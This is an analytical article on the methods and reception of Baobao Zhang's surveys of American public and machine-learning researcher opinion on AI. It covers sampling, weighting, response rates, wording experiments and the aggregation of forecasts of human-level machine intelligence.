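# Baobao Zhang's surveys of attitudes toward AI: methods and reception

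## The surveys and how respondents were chosen

Baobao Zhang is a political scientist who studies what the public and technical experts think about artificial intelligence (AI). She was a doctoral candidate at Yale when her first large AI survey came out in January 2019, finished her degree in 2020, and held postdoctoral posts at MIT and Cornell. According to her Maxwell School faculty page, she joined Syracuse University in 2021 and is now its Maxwell Dean Associate Professor of the Politics of AI.

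Much of Zhang's work on AI opinion is based on two surveys. For the survey of the public, she and Allan Dafoe, then director of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, hired the polling firm YouGov to question 2,000 American adults online between 6 and 14 June 2018. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), funded by the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and the foundation Good Ventures, reported the full results. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020), a shorter conference paper, covered the questions on governance.

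The 2019 researcher survey went to people who publish in machine learning. Zhang and Dafoe ran it with Markus Anderljung, Noemi Dreksler, Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, mostly in September and October, and 524 researchers responded. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the answers on trust, safety and military work, *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports those on emigration, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the forecasts. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund also paid for part of this survey, alongside Open Philanthropy and the Minerva Research Initiative, a US Defense Department programme for social science. *Forecasting AI Progress* also lists support from the Long-Term Future Fund and fellowships from the OECD and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation.

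A sampling frame is the list that represents the population a survey describes. Researchers draw a probability sample at random from such a list, whereas an opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. Matching means choosing respondents who resemble the target population, and weighting means counting some answers more than others to correct the differences that remain. In a survey experiment, respondents randomly receive different wordings or messages, so that researchers can attribute differences in the answers to the wording or message. HLMI (high-level or human-level machine intelligence) is AI that does all or nearly all human tasks better than people, though each survey defines it differently.

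### How YouGov built the public sample

YouGov selects respondents from a panel of volunteers because it has no list of all American adults. Its method is meant to make the selected group resemble a random sample of the country's adults.

The firm began with the full one-year sample of the US Census Bureau's 2016 American Community Survey, a very large household survey. It divided the records into strata and drew people from each, using the Bureau's weights, so that the frame had roughly the make-up of the adult population. The frame served as a template, and nobody in it answered a question about AI.

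Next, YouGov interviewed 2,387 members of its panel and matched them to the sampling frame on gender, age, race and education. It kept the 2,000 who together best matched the frame and dropped the other 387.

Matching on four traits leaves some imbalance, so YouGov then weighted the respondents. It pooled the 2,000 respondents with the people in the frame and used logistic regression to estimate each person's probability of belonging to the frame, based on age, gender, race or ethnicity, years of education and region. People with a high estimated probability, or propensity score, have traits that are more common in the frame than among the respondents. YouGov divided the frame's scores into ten equal groups (deciles) and weighted the respondents so that each decile's share of them matched its share of the frame. For example, if a decile holds 10% of the frame but only 7% of the respondents,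 each respondent in it counts as about 1.4 people.

The last adjustment matched the sample to the 2016 presidential vote and to a four-way breakdown by gender, age, race and education. With two categories for gender and four for each of the others, that breakdown has 128 cells, with an average of about sixteen respondents each. This is adequate for averages across the whole sample, but estimates for small groups rest on far fewer responses. Only 176 respondents, for example, were 73 or older.

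### What weighting can repair

If the panel has too few people without a college degree, weighting corrects for the shortage and for any distortion in opinion due purely to it. But people who join panels may still differ from people of the same age, sex, race, education, region and vote who don't, and weighting can't correct for that. Undark (2024), a science magazine, noted that even a weighted poll includes only Americans who are willing to answer a pollster.

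Familiarity with technology is an obvious possible source of bias in a survey about AI. Before weighting, 735 of the 2,000 respondents reported experience in computer science or programming. Zhang and Dafoe found that 58% of people with this experience supported developing AI, compared with 31% of those without it. The matching and weighting did not account for this experience. If the weighted sample still had ten percentage points too many people with it, the headline figure of 41% support would be almost three points too high. No one knows whether the sample had such an excess, and weighting by education would remove some of any excess. The weights also left out employment, which matters for questions about automation at work.

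For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to AI and its military use, the polling firm Ipsos filled demographic quotas from its own online panel in early 2026. The paper still lists undercoverage of people less comfortable using the internet among the limits of such panels, and its quotas target the internet-using population.

The best recent evidence on the size of the resulting error comes from *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, a Pew Research Center study by Mercer and Lau (2023). They used 28 benchmarks from government data to check the weighted results of three opt-in samples and three panels recruited by random sampling of addresses or telephone numbers. The randomly recruited panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the opt-in samples. The most accurate opt-in sample was off by an average of 5.0 points.

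All three opt-in samples came close on how Americans voted in 2020, on citizenship and on proficiency in English. But on average they overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points and understated the share who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12. This raises a doubt about the 2018 public survey, which YouGov weighted partly on an election result, because a sample can match an election result and still be well off on other matters.

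YouGov, which is not a neutral party since it sells the panel, accepts that internet samples contain too many people with a strong interest in politics, but notes that telephone samples have the same fault. To correct for this, it selects or weights respondents by characteristics such as past vote, party and ideology, as well as demographics, wherever a reliable benchmark exists. In *Pew Research*, a page of its reply to an earlier Pew evaluation, YouGov claims to be more accurate than its competitors. It explains that it can select people by the party and ideology they reported at a previous election, whereas a one-off telephone poll has no such record.

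Random recruitment also doesn't produce a fully random sample. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) describes how some people decline to join these panels, others skip individual surveys, and others drop out altogether. The Pew Research Center knows the chance that it will select a given address, but not the chance that the person living there will agree to take part. All three of its probability-based panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points. Both kinds of survey therefore rely on statistical adjustment, and a carefully matched sample is a reasonable choice when money is short.

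Still, the gap between 5.8 and 2.6 is real, and YouGov's argument only partly helps the 2018 public survey, because the procedure used just one of the political variables the firm recommends, the 2016 vote, and used it at the weighting stage. Pew's figures come from three numbered samples and depend on Pew's choice of benchmarks, and the center cautions that other weights or benchmarks might have changed the ranking. The figures are only a guide to the likely size of the error in a survey like Zhang and Dafoe's, and there is no official benchmark for attitudes to AI to check against.

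Zhang and Dafoe call their survey nationally representative. That is fair for the demographic mix and the 2016 vote, but for anything else it is an assumption with some reasoning behind it. The published margins of error cover only random sampling error. They are about two points either way for a question that all 2,000 people answered, slightly more after weighting, and nearly four for questions about a particular company or agency, which about a third of respondents saw. Panel error is additional, so it makes sense to read 41% support as "around two in five". But errors of the size Pew measured could hardly produce the gap between college graduates (57%) and people with a high school education or less (29%). Zhang and Dafoe described their findings as "more suggestive than conclusive", more because the subject was new and the questionnaire broad than because of the panel.

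### The researchers

For the 2019 researcher survey, Zhang and her colleagues compiled a list of researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences of 2018, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), and emailed them. Each respondent had a one-in-ten chance of winning a $250 gift card, an expected payment of $25 for a questionnaire that took a median of 17 minutes. The team also wrote to respondents from the 2016 researcher survey by Katja Grace, Zhang and other colleagues, who make up the recontacted group.

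With a list, one can calculate a response rate. Here the published papers disagree.

| Paper | People contacted | Responses | Rate | Recontacted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 3,030 | 524 | 17% | Part of the total |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | Separate: 84 replies from 352 people (24%) |

Zwetsloot and colleagues give the same figures as the 2021 governance paper and also count the recontacted group among the 3,030. One total may therefore include the group while the other leaves it out, but adding 352 to 2,652 gives 3,004, which is 26 short. If the 84 replies are separate from the 524, there were 608 responses, a rate of 20% for everyone contacted. If the 84 are already included in the 524, only 440 of the newly contacted authors replied, or 17% of them. None of the three papers reconciles the figures. The 2022 paper also has a regression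 on who in the recontacted group replied, which covers 472 people, while the text gives 352. The discrepancies matter little, since the response rate is between 17% and 20% on any reading, but it helps to name the source paper when quoting a single figure.

The 524 respondents include people who answered only part of the questionnaire. For the forecasts, Zhang and colleagues dropped 214 who had skipped those questions, 12 whose probabilities fell over time when they should have risen, and two who had typed unintelligible text. That left 296 people, or 11% of the authors contacted. Because of a technical error, part of the sample received a questionnaire with some questions missing. The team sent out a corrected version, which people completed between 10 and 14 March 2020, so the 2019 survey includes some answers from five months later.

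Even the lower rate of 17% is respectable for this population. In May 2024, researchers invited authors from a wider set of conferences to take a survey about whether AI could have experiences, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), and 6.2% ended up in the sample. But a response rate alone is weak evidence about bias, which depends on whether the people who answered differ from those who didn't. To check this, Zhang and her colleagues drew a random sample of 446 non-respondents and looked up their careers on public web pages, a step that is rare in surveys of experts.

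| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Currently PhD students | 33% | 20% |
| Work in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Work in North America | 54% | 59% |
| Male | 91% | 89% |

The h-index measures both output and influence. A researcher with an h-index of 14 has 14 papers with at least 14 citations each. The first three differences in the table remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the others could be due to chance. Respondents were generally more junior, less cited and more likely to work at universities.

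Zhang and colleagues report these differences openly and conclude that they see no evidence of "concerning levels of response bias". But their own test, which used all the traits together to predict who had responded, firmly rejects the hypothesis that respondents and non-respondents are alike (p < 0.001). The results could still be right, because differences in seniority distort an average only if junior and senior people answer differently. For the forecasts, there is some sign that they don't. In the 2022 paper's regressions, neither citations, nor academic employment, nor years since the first degree significantly predicted when a researcher expected HLMI. However, 289 forecasts are not many for detecting such effects, and the governance questions need their own check. It would have been safer to conclude that there was no sign that the known differences matter much for the forecasts.

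A researcher's web page doesn't show how much they care about the survey's topic. Researchers who already worry about the effects of AI may be more willing to spend 15 minutes answering questions about them, which would inflate results such as the 68% who wanted safety research to have more priority. One precaution is to keep the invitation vague. Researchers invited to take the survey for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* were told only that it was about AI, which makes it harder to self-select by topic, though it may also affect the response rate.

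The recontacted group is also skewed, because researchers with first degrees from Asia were less likely to reply again. They made up 29% of those who did not reply and 14% of those who did. This could affect the forecasts, because Zhang and colleagues found that these researchers expected HLMI considerably sooner than those with first degrees from North America.

### Who was never on the list

Even with a perfect response rate, the survey would have covered only people with a paper at NeurIPS or ICML. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may underweight researchers in industry who work on products and publish less. It also omits researchers who publish mainly at other conferences, and engineers who build and deploy systems without writing papers. The team had a good reason for choosing these two conferences, since the 2016 researcher survey had used them and this allowed a comparison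 across three years. In headlines about this survey, however, "AI researchers" means people with papers at two conferences in one year.

The researchers surveyed worked or studied in 27 countries. Of the 452 whose residence Zwetsloot and colleagues could establish, 209 lived in the United States and 21 in China. The public sample was entirely American, so some of the differences the 2021 governance paper reports between researchers and the public may come from nationality rather than expertise. For trust in the US military, the paper addresses this by including only researchers who work in the United States, but that leaves 56 answers.

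### Pre-registration and access to the data

Zhang and co-authors pre-registered their analysis for both surveys on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, meaning they filed a plan before they looked at the data. This makes it harder to try many analyses and publish the one that happens to look significant, but it doesn't affect who is in the sample. Zhang and Dafoe say they registered "nearly all" of the analysis in their 2020 paper. In the forecasting paper, Zhang and colleagues made one important change to the plan, using a different method to combine individual forecasts. They disclosed and explained the change, and ran the planned method as well.

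In both surveys, Zhang and her coauthors generally followed the routine practice of replacing "don't know" and blank answers with the average for the whole sample. This leaves overall averages unchanged but pulls groups with many missing answers toward that average, so true differences between groups may be somewhat larger than the published ones.

Zhang and Dafoe put the answers to the 2018 public survey and their analysis code on the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so anyone who distrusts YouGov's weights can build new ones and compare the results. The surveyed researchers' individual answers are not available. Zhang and colleagues had promised respondents privacy and told the ethics boards that reviewed the study that they would not share individual results. The population is also small enough that a country, an employer and a citation count could together identify a person. They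 published breakdowns by background and workplace instead. The promise was sensible and may have helped the response rate, but it means that outsiders cannot reweight the researchers' answers to see how much the missing senior people would have changed the results.

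## Question wording and the experiments that tested it

Zhang and Dafoe gave each respondent to their 2018 public survey only part of the questionnaire. Half the respondents finished within 13 minutes, far less time than the full questionnaire would have taken. For example, each respondent saw a random five of 13 short descriptions of governance challenges, such as protecting data privacy and preventing AI-assisted cyber attacks. For each challenge, they asked how likely it was to affect large numbers of people in the United States within ten years, how likely it was to do so around the world, and how important it was for governments and tech companies to manage it. Each respondent therefore answered 15 of these questions instead of 39. Zhang and Dafoe also showed each respondent a random selection from 15 global risks and from two lists of organisations that might develop or manage AI.

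Each respondent rated a random selection of the challenges, so the 738 to 807 people who rated any one challenge are a random part of the sample, and the method adds no bias. It does reduce precision, which matters when ranking the challenges. On a scale from 0 ("not at all important") to 3 ("very important"), all 13 challenges averaged between 2.47 and 2.62, each with a margin of error of roughly 0.05. The highest-rated challenge, data privacy, scored clearly above the lowest, critical AI systems failures, but most challenges next to each other in the ranking scored too similarly to tell which one respondents considered more important.

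The full questionnaire and answers are in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*. It lists 1,073 people as rating the risk of food crises, but only between 573 and 666 as rating each of the other global risks. If respondents had been equally likely to be asked about each risk, the count for food crises would not be so much higher, and the report does not explain the difference.

### What people take "AI" to mean

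In the first of four experiments on wording, each respondent received one of four terms, without a definition, and ticked which of ten products they thought used it. All ten use AI or machine learning.

| Product | "AI" | "Automation" | "Machine learning" | "Robotics" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | 63% | 67% | 59% | 45% |
| Google Search | 36% | 52% | 45% | 22% |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28% | 45% | 38% | 18% |
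| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% | 68% | 53% | 60% |
| Social robots | 64% | 64% | 59% | 62% |
| Industrial robots | 40% | 65% | 37% | 68% |

The term made a significant difference for nine of the ten products, with social robots the exception. These differences remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each test when many are run. People seem to associate AI much more with machines that talk or move than with software that works in the background.

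The shares of respondents who ticked each product are probably too low, though. Nearly a third of those asked about "robotics" did not tick industrial robots. Zhang and Dafoe suspected inattention, and the regressions in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* support this. Respondents ticked about 0.28 fewer products for each minute they finished faster than the median time, while taking longer than the median made almost no difference. Since the people who rushed were spread across the terms, the comparison between terms is still sound.

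Respondents read a definition of AI only after this exercise. They then saw five uses of AI, chosen at random from a list of 14, and said whether they supported its development. Most of the 14 uses are helpful or harmless, such as translating languages, blocking spam and diagnosing skin cancer, and none is a weapon. The headline figure of 41% support therefore came after a fairly friendly introduction to AI. Zhang and Dafoe's report doesn't show whether support varied with the uses people saw, although the random selection would have made that easy to check.

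### Careful management and jobs

The second experiment used a statement from the European Union's 2017 Eurobarometer survey that robots and AI "require careful management". A third of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents saw the statement about AI and robots, a third about AI alone and a third about robots alone. Agreement was 82%, 84% and 82% respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Zhang and Dafoe therefore pooled the groups and reported 82% agreement in the US, compared with 88% in the EU.

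The gap in agreement between the US and the EU comes from people who chose "don't know", who made up 12% of respondents in the US and 5% in the EU. Among those with an opinion, 93% agreed in both places. But it is hard to imagine anyone arguing for careless management, so changing the wording of the statement could make little difference.

The third experiment concerned jobs. Between 1983 and 2003, the US National Science Foundation asked Americans eight times whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated, without giving a time frame. Zhang and Dafoe changed the wording to "automation and AI" and tested whether adding a time frame affected the answers.

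| Time frame | Agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 27% | 49% | 24% |
| 10 years | 21% | 53% | 26% |
| 20 years | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| 50 years | 22% | 54% | 24% |

None of the differences in average agreement was significant. Zhang and Dafoe found this puzzling, since people who expect machines to take over more and more tasks should be more pessimistic about jobs in 50 years than in ten. They suggest that respondents expect a difficult decade before institutions adapt. Alternatively, many people may have answered the general question of whether AI is bad for jobs and paid little attention to the date. The survey can't separate these explanations because each person saw only one time frame.

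The missing date does not seem to affect the comparison with the older surveys. Agreement was 12 points lower than in 2003 and "don't know" answers were 18 points higher, but the comparison might still be unreliable because the NSF had named a different technology and interviewed people by telephone.

### The arms race messages

The fourth experiment tested arguments. Everyone, the control group included, first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the US and China was beginning, with billions of dollars going into autonomous weapons, surveillance and other systems. The control group read nothing further, and each of the other groups read one more message:

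- **Nationalism:** the US should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a leaked memo comparing China's programme to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risks:** a race could lead to catastrophic accidents, with Elon Musk's warning about World War Three.
- **Common humanity:** the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents, with Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be a disaster or, if people manage it well, a force for good.

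Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the US should invest more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and the other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages.

Only the war-risks message had a detectable effect, and only on support for military investment. The size of the effect is unclear in the original, because support falls "slightly" in the summary of Zhang and Dafoe's report but by 27% in the chapter on the experiment, the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. The statistical appendix has no table of treatment effects, but the effect can be calculated from the published answers. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), the average was about 0.61 in the control group and 0.45 after the message. The difference before rounding is about 0.17 points,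 or 27% of the control group's average.

That percentage means very little, because zero on this scale is just the number assigned to a neutral answer. If the same answers are numbered from 1 to 5, the fall is under 5%. Agreement went from 49% to 46% and disagreement from 14% to 20%, so "slightly" is an accurate description.

The evidence for even this small effect is weak. A rough calculation from the published percentages, ignoring the survey weights, gives a margin of error of about 0.14 points. The effect would pass the usual significance test if it were the only comparison, but three messages and two statements made six comparisons, and it would fail the Bonferroni correction that Zhang and Dafoe used elsewhere in the survey. The common-humanity message also contained the whole warning about catastrophic accidents, yet respondents who read it supported investment as much as the control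 group did. If the effect is real, it may come more from Musk's sentence about a world war than from the explanation of how a race goes wrong.

The design may also have hidden part of any effect, since the control group had already heard about an arms race. One of the 13 governance challenges was the US-China arms race, with a description almost identical to the war-risks paragraph. About 38% of respondents saw it, and the order of the questionnaire suggests that they did so before the experiment. Some of the control group had therefore probably read nearly the same text as the treatment a few minutes earlier. The experiment is weak evidence of how such messages affect people who are new to them.

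### What happened to "don't know"

Almost every question offered "I don't know" as an answer. Percentages such as the 41% count it as a separate category, but in regressions and summary figures, such as means and medians, it is replaced with the overall average. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*, that average is weighted and calculated regardless of which version of the question people saw. If "don't know" and blank answers exceeded a tenth of the total, the regression also included a variable marking them.

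The rule keeps everyone in the analysis, which matters in an experiment because if a message makes some people unsure and the analyst drops them, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. Zhang and Dafoe also checked that no version of a question produced significantly more "don't know" answers than another. The rule shrinks the effects only a little. The war-risks message lowered support for investment by 0.17 points with the rule, and by 0.19 points when only people who gave an opinion were counted.

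The rule works less well for medians, as one of the survey's best-known results shows. Zhang and Dafoe defined HLMI as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, and reported that the median respondent saw a 54% chance of it by 2028. But respondents chose among seven ranges, which Zhang and Dafoe converted to midpoints, and none of the midpoints is 54%. The table lists the answers in order, with the "don't know" answers at the value the rule gives them.

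| Chance of HLMI by 2028 | Value used | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 5–20% | 12.5% | 8.2% | 12.7% |
| 20–40% | 30% | 14.8% | 27.5% |
| 40–60% | 50% | 20.3% | 47.8% |
| Don't know or blank | 54.1% | 13.0% | 60.8% |
| 60–80% | 70% | 21.1% | 81.9% |
| 80–95% | 87.5% | 10.7% | 92.6% |
| Over 95% | 97.5% | 7.4% | 100% |

The "median respondent" who predicts 54% made no prediction, because the median falls among the people who said they didn't know. Among those who did answer, the median choice was 40–60%. The 54% figure is off by only about four points, and the medians for 2038 (70%) and 2068 (88%) are the same with or without the rule for "don't know" answers.

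A bigger problem is that 40–60% was also the middle option. Zhang and Dafoe noticed a similar problem in the answers about global risks, which, taken literally, implied that about eight of the 15 would happen within ten years. They suggested that people might have centred their answers on the middle of the scale, and warned against reading the likelihoods literally. The same warning applies to HLMI, where some people may have chosen the middle option because they didn't know.

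### Comparing the public with researchers

Asked whether HLMI would be good for humanity, 27% of the public chose one of the two good outcomes and 34% chose one of the two bad ones. The 34% includes the 12% of the public who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". That 12% isn't directly comparable to the 9% that AI researchers gave the same outcome in the 2016 researcher survey, because it is a share of people who each picked a single outcome, while the 9% is an average of the probabilities researchers assigned when dividing 100% among the outcomes. If every researcher had put the chance of catastrophe at 9%, the average would be 9% even though none of them expected it. Someone in the public sample who chose "on balance good" might also see a 9% chance of extinction, but the survey would not record it.

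Zhang and Dafoe tried to put the public and researchers on one scale from −2 to +2, and reported scores of −0.17 for the public and 0.08 for researchers. The researchers' score looks wrong. They assigned an average probability of 27% to "extremely good" and 9% to "extremely bad", which alone contributes +0.36. For the total to be 0.08, they would have had to rate "on balance bad" 28 percentage points more likely than "on balance good", which is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Dafoe's description of them as expecting more benefit than harm. The real gap between the groups is probably wider than the published one.

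The forecasts have a similar problem. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the public's answers using the 2016 survey's method, the chance of HLMI reached 50% in 2026, compared with 2061 for researchers. But the researchers were given a stricter definition, which required machines to beat all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that this explains a 35-year gap, and they may be right. They cite a 2017 pilot that they say used the researchers' definition and still produced early dates. However, the pilot wording they reproduce refers to "the intelligence of an average human being", which is an easier standard, so the pilot doesn't show whether the definition explains the gap.

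In the 2019 researcher survey, Zhang and colleagues reused the list of 13 governance challenges with some changes. The public had rated the need to prevent the "escalation of a U.S.-China AI arms race" at 2.52 out of 3, after reading a description that mentioned nuclear weapons. Researchers rated "reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" at 1.77. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their phrasing may have lowered the researchers' rating, because a researcher can take the risk seriously and still doubt that careful management by companies and governments would help.

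Zhang and Dafoe described "critical AI systems failure" to the public as accidents that could kill at least 10% of all humans. Respondents still rated it the least important of the 13 issues, which Zhang and Dafoe attributed to people discounting unlikely events. Yet the same respondents gave it, on average, a 55% chance of affecting large numbers of Americans within ten years. Few of them can have been thinking of the death of a tenth of humanity, and many probably responded to the label. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers consider such failures slightly more important than the public does, but they don't mention the death toll in the public's version. That comparison depends on how closely the two groups' descriptions matched, and the shared label doesn't guarantee that they did.

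The questions on trust also differed. The public rated its confidence in organisations to develop AI, or to manage its development and use. Researchers had to suppose that an organisation could strongly shape advanced AI, and then say how far they would trust it to act in the public interest. The public rated seven actors, including Google and Microsoft, on both of its questions, so those ratings can be used to judge how much the wording matters. Each actor's two averages differed by at most 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 3. The gaps between the public and researchers are far larger. The US military averaged 1.56 among the public and 0.73 among researchers (counting only those who work in the US), while the United Nations averaged 1.06 among the public and 1.74 among researchers. Differences in wording are unlikely to explain gaps that large, though they make the exact figures unreliable.

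### Do people have opinions to measure?

A common criticism of polls about new technology is that many people have no settled view and make one up on the spot. This could easily have happened in 2018, since Zhang and Dafoe cite a poll from the year before in which nearly half of Americans said they were unfamiliar with AI. Even in December 2022, the Pew Research Center (2023) found that only 26% had heard or read a lot about it, and the figure was 33% by the following summer.

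The "don't know" option let such people avoid giving an opinion, and between a tenth and a quarter of respondents chose it on most of the questions discussed here. Zhang and Dafoe also made modest claims for their results, which they said "raise more questions than they answer". The experiments are more ambiguous evidence, because answers that stay the same when the wording changes may come from people with firm opinions or from people who don't read closely. For the time frames on jobs, inattentive reading is at least as plausible an explanation as firm opinions.

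A related criticism is that people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. This affects only some of the questions, since those on support, trust and importance used other scales. It also did not decide the result on jobs, where about twice as many people disagreed as agreed. It is a more serious concern for the finding that 82% wanted careful management, and for the arms race questions, where nearly half the control group agreed with investing more in military AI and nearly half agreed with cooperating with China. Answers to those two statements were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). Zhang and Dafoe conclude that many people see the two policies as compatible, but a tendency to agree would also help hide any conflict between them.

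Later surveys have used formats that avoid the problem. In its 2023 survey, the Pew Research Center asked whether the growing use of AI made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, and randomly switched the order of the first two answers. For its February 2026 survey on AI, Pew randomly assigned panel members to one of two forms, which allows a direct test of two wordings (Pew Research Center, 2026). Zhang and Dafoe's experiments varied the technology, the time frame and the message, but not the direction of the statement. They could have measured respondents' tendency to agree in the same way, by giving half the sample a statement that AI needs no special management.

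## Forecast questions and the link to Grace et al. and AI Impacts

The 2019 researcher survey partly repeated a 2016 survey that Zhang and Dafoe had both worked on. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) report the 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They wrote to 1,634 authors from the 2015 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and received 352 replies (21%). They asked when HLMI would arrive, when AI would manage 32 narrower tasks, or "milestones", and whether HLMI would be good for humanity. Zhang and her colleagues surveyed the same kind of people in 2019 but changed many of the questions, whereas Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, repeated the 2016 survey almost word for word in 2022 and 2023.

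### What changed in 2019

The 2016 survey defined HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this "a very high bar", since it covers physical as well as intellectual tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave their new respondents a less demanding definition, under which machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. The tasks came from O*NET, a dataset of what current occupations require. The new definition left out cost, and the new respondents were not asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The recontacted group kept the old wording.

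The new definition is close to the one the American public read in 2018. Researchers who read the new one still gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, while the public gave the same chance by 2026, so an easier definition explains little of the gap.

The 2016 team asked when each milestone would be "feasible", meaning that a leading lab could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Zhang and colleagues asked when each would be "achieved and made public", which is easier to check but harder to satisfy. An earlier date in 2019 should therefore mean that researchers had become more optimistic. The date moved earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones that both surveys covered, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that beliefs must have changed in such cases.

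That is too strong, because the 2019 survey also used different dates. Half the respondents estimated the chance of reaching each milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016, and within 1, 5 and 10 years in 2019. Ten years was therefore the nearest date in 2016 and the furthest in 2019, so anyone who spreads their answers across the available range would give it a higher chance in 2019. One milestone was matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The median estimate of the chance of this within ten years rose from 5% to 50%.

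The other half of respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of being reached, a question without this problem. Their median estimate for a 50% chance on the Putnam also fell, from 35 years away to 12.5, so some of the shift was probably real, though each median comes from only about 20 people.

### The definition of AI safety research

In 2016, 48% of researchers wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research (AI Impacts later put the figure at 49%). In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that 68% did. But the 2016 definition covered only research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, beyond any reduction that comes from improving AI's capabilities. Its examples included long-term existential risk and formal verification. Zhang and colleagues described AI safety as "broadly defined", and people may be more willing to support a broader cause.

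AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* returned to the original definition and found that 69% wanted more priority. Most of the rise came from people who wanted "much more" priority, whose share grew from 14% to 33%. The increase was therefore real by 2022, but it is impossible to tell how much of it had happened by 2019.

### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave three points for each forecast. In the fixed-years version of the HLMI question, new respondents in 2019 gave the chance that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities version they gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

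The researchers then fitted a gamma curve, which rises from zero towards 100%, to each person's three answers. Two numbers define the curve, a shape that sets its form and a scale that stretches it over a longer or shorter time. With a shape of 2 and a scale of *s* years, for example, the chance that the event has happened within *t* years is 1 − (1 + *t*/*s*)e^(−*t*/*s*). The fitted shape and scale are the ones that bring the curve closest to the three answers.

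In 2016 the team combined these curves by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues instead drew one curve using the median shape and the median scale. For example, if three people's curves all had a shape of 2, with scales of 5, 20 and 60 years, the 2019 method would produce a curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of 20 years.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
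|---|---|---|---|
| Person with scale 5 | 3 years | 8 years | 19 years |
| Person with scale 20 | 11 years | 34 years | 78 years |
| Person with scale 60 | 32 years | 101 years | 233 years |
| Median parameters (2019) | 11 years | 34 years | 78 years |
| Averaged probabilities (2016) | 5 years | 29 years | 148 years |

The median-parameters curve is that of the middle person. The averaged curve is much flatter, reaching only 76% at 78 years. It includes both the disagreement between people and each person's own uncertainty, whereas the median method leaves out most of the disagreement. The median method is better for showing what a typical researcher thinks, but its curve makes the group look more certain than it is.

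The same thing happens with real answers. In the 2016 data, the 10% date for HLMI is 2025 with averaging and 2032 with median parameters, while the 50% dates are only three years apart (2061 with averaging and 2058 with median parameters). Zhang and colleagues chose the median method because there is evidence that it produces more accurate forecasts, and because extreme answers affect it less. They attribute the steepness of its curve partly to the use of gamma curves, which have to reach 100% eventually even for someone who thinks HLMI may never come. But the averaging method uses gamma curves too, so this can't explain why the median method's curve is steeper.

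The median method can also put the group's date as early as the earliest individual's, which the example hides because all three people's curves have the same shape. If the shapes were instead 1, 2 and 10 and the scales 100, 10 and 5, the three people would expect a 50% chance after about 69, 17 and 48 years. The median shape is 2 and the median scale is 10, so the group's date would be 17 years, the earliest of the three. No such distortion seems to have occurred in 2019, when the two methods gave nearly the same 50% date. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement.

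### When researchers expected HLMI

| Survey | Definition | Method | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Every task | Averaged | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2016, reanalysed | Every task | Median parameters | 2032 | 2058 |
| 2019, new respondents | Over 90% of tasks | Median parameters | 2034 | 2060 |
| 2019, recontacted group | Every task | Median parameters | 2042 | 2076 |
| 2022 | Every task | Averaged | 2029 | 2060 |
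| 2023 | Every task | Averaged | 2027 | 2047 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the move from 2058 to 2060 as stability, but the new definition set an easier target, which ought to have produced an earlier date. Either researchers had become more pessimistic about the pace of progress in those three years, which the new definition concealed, or they paid little attention to the definition.

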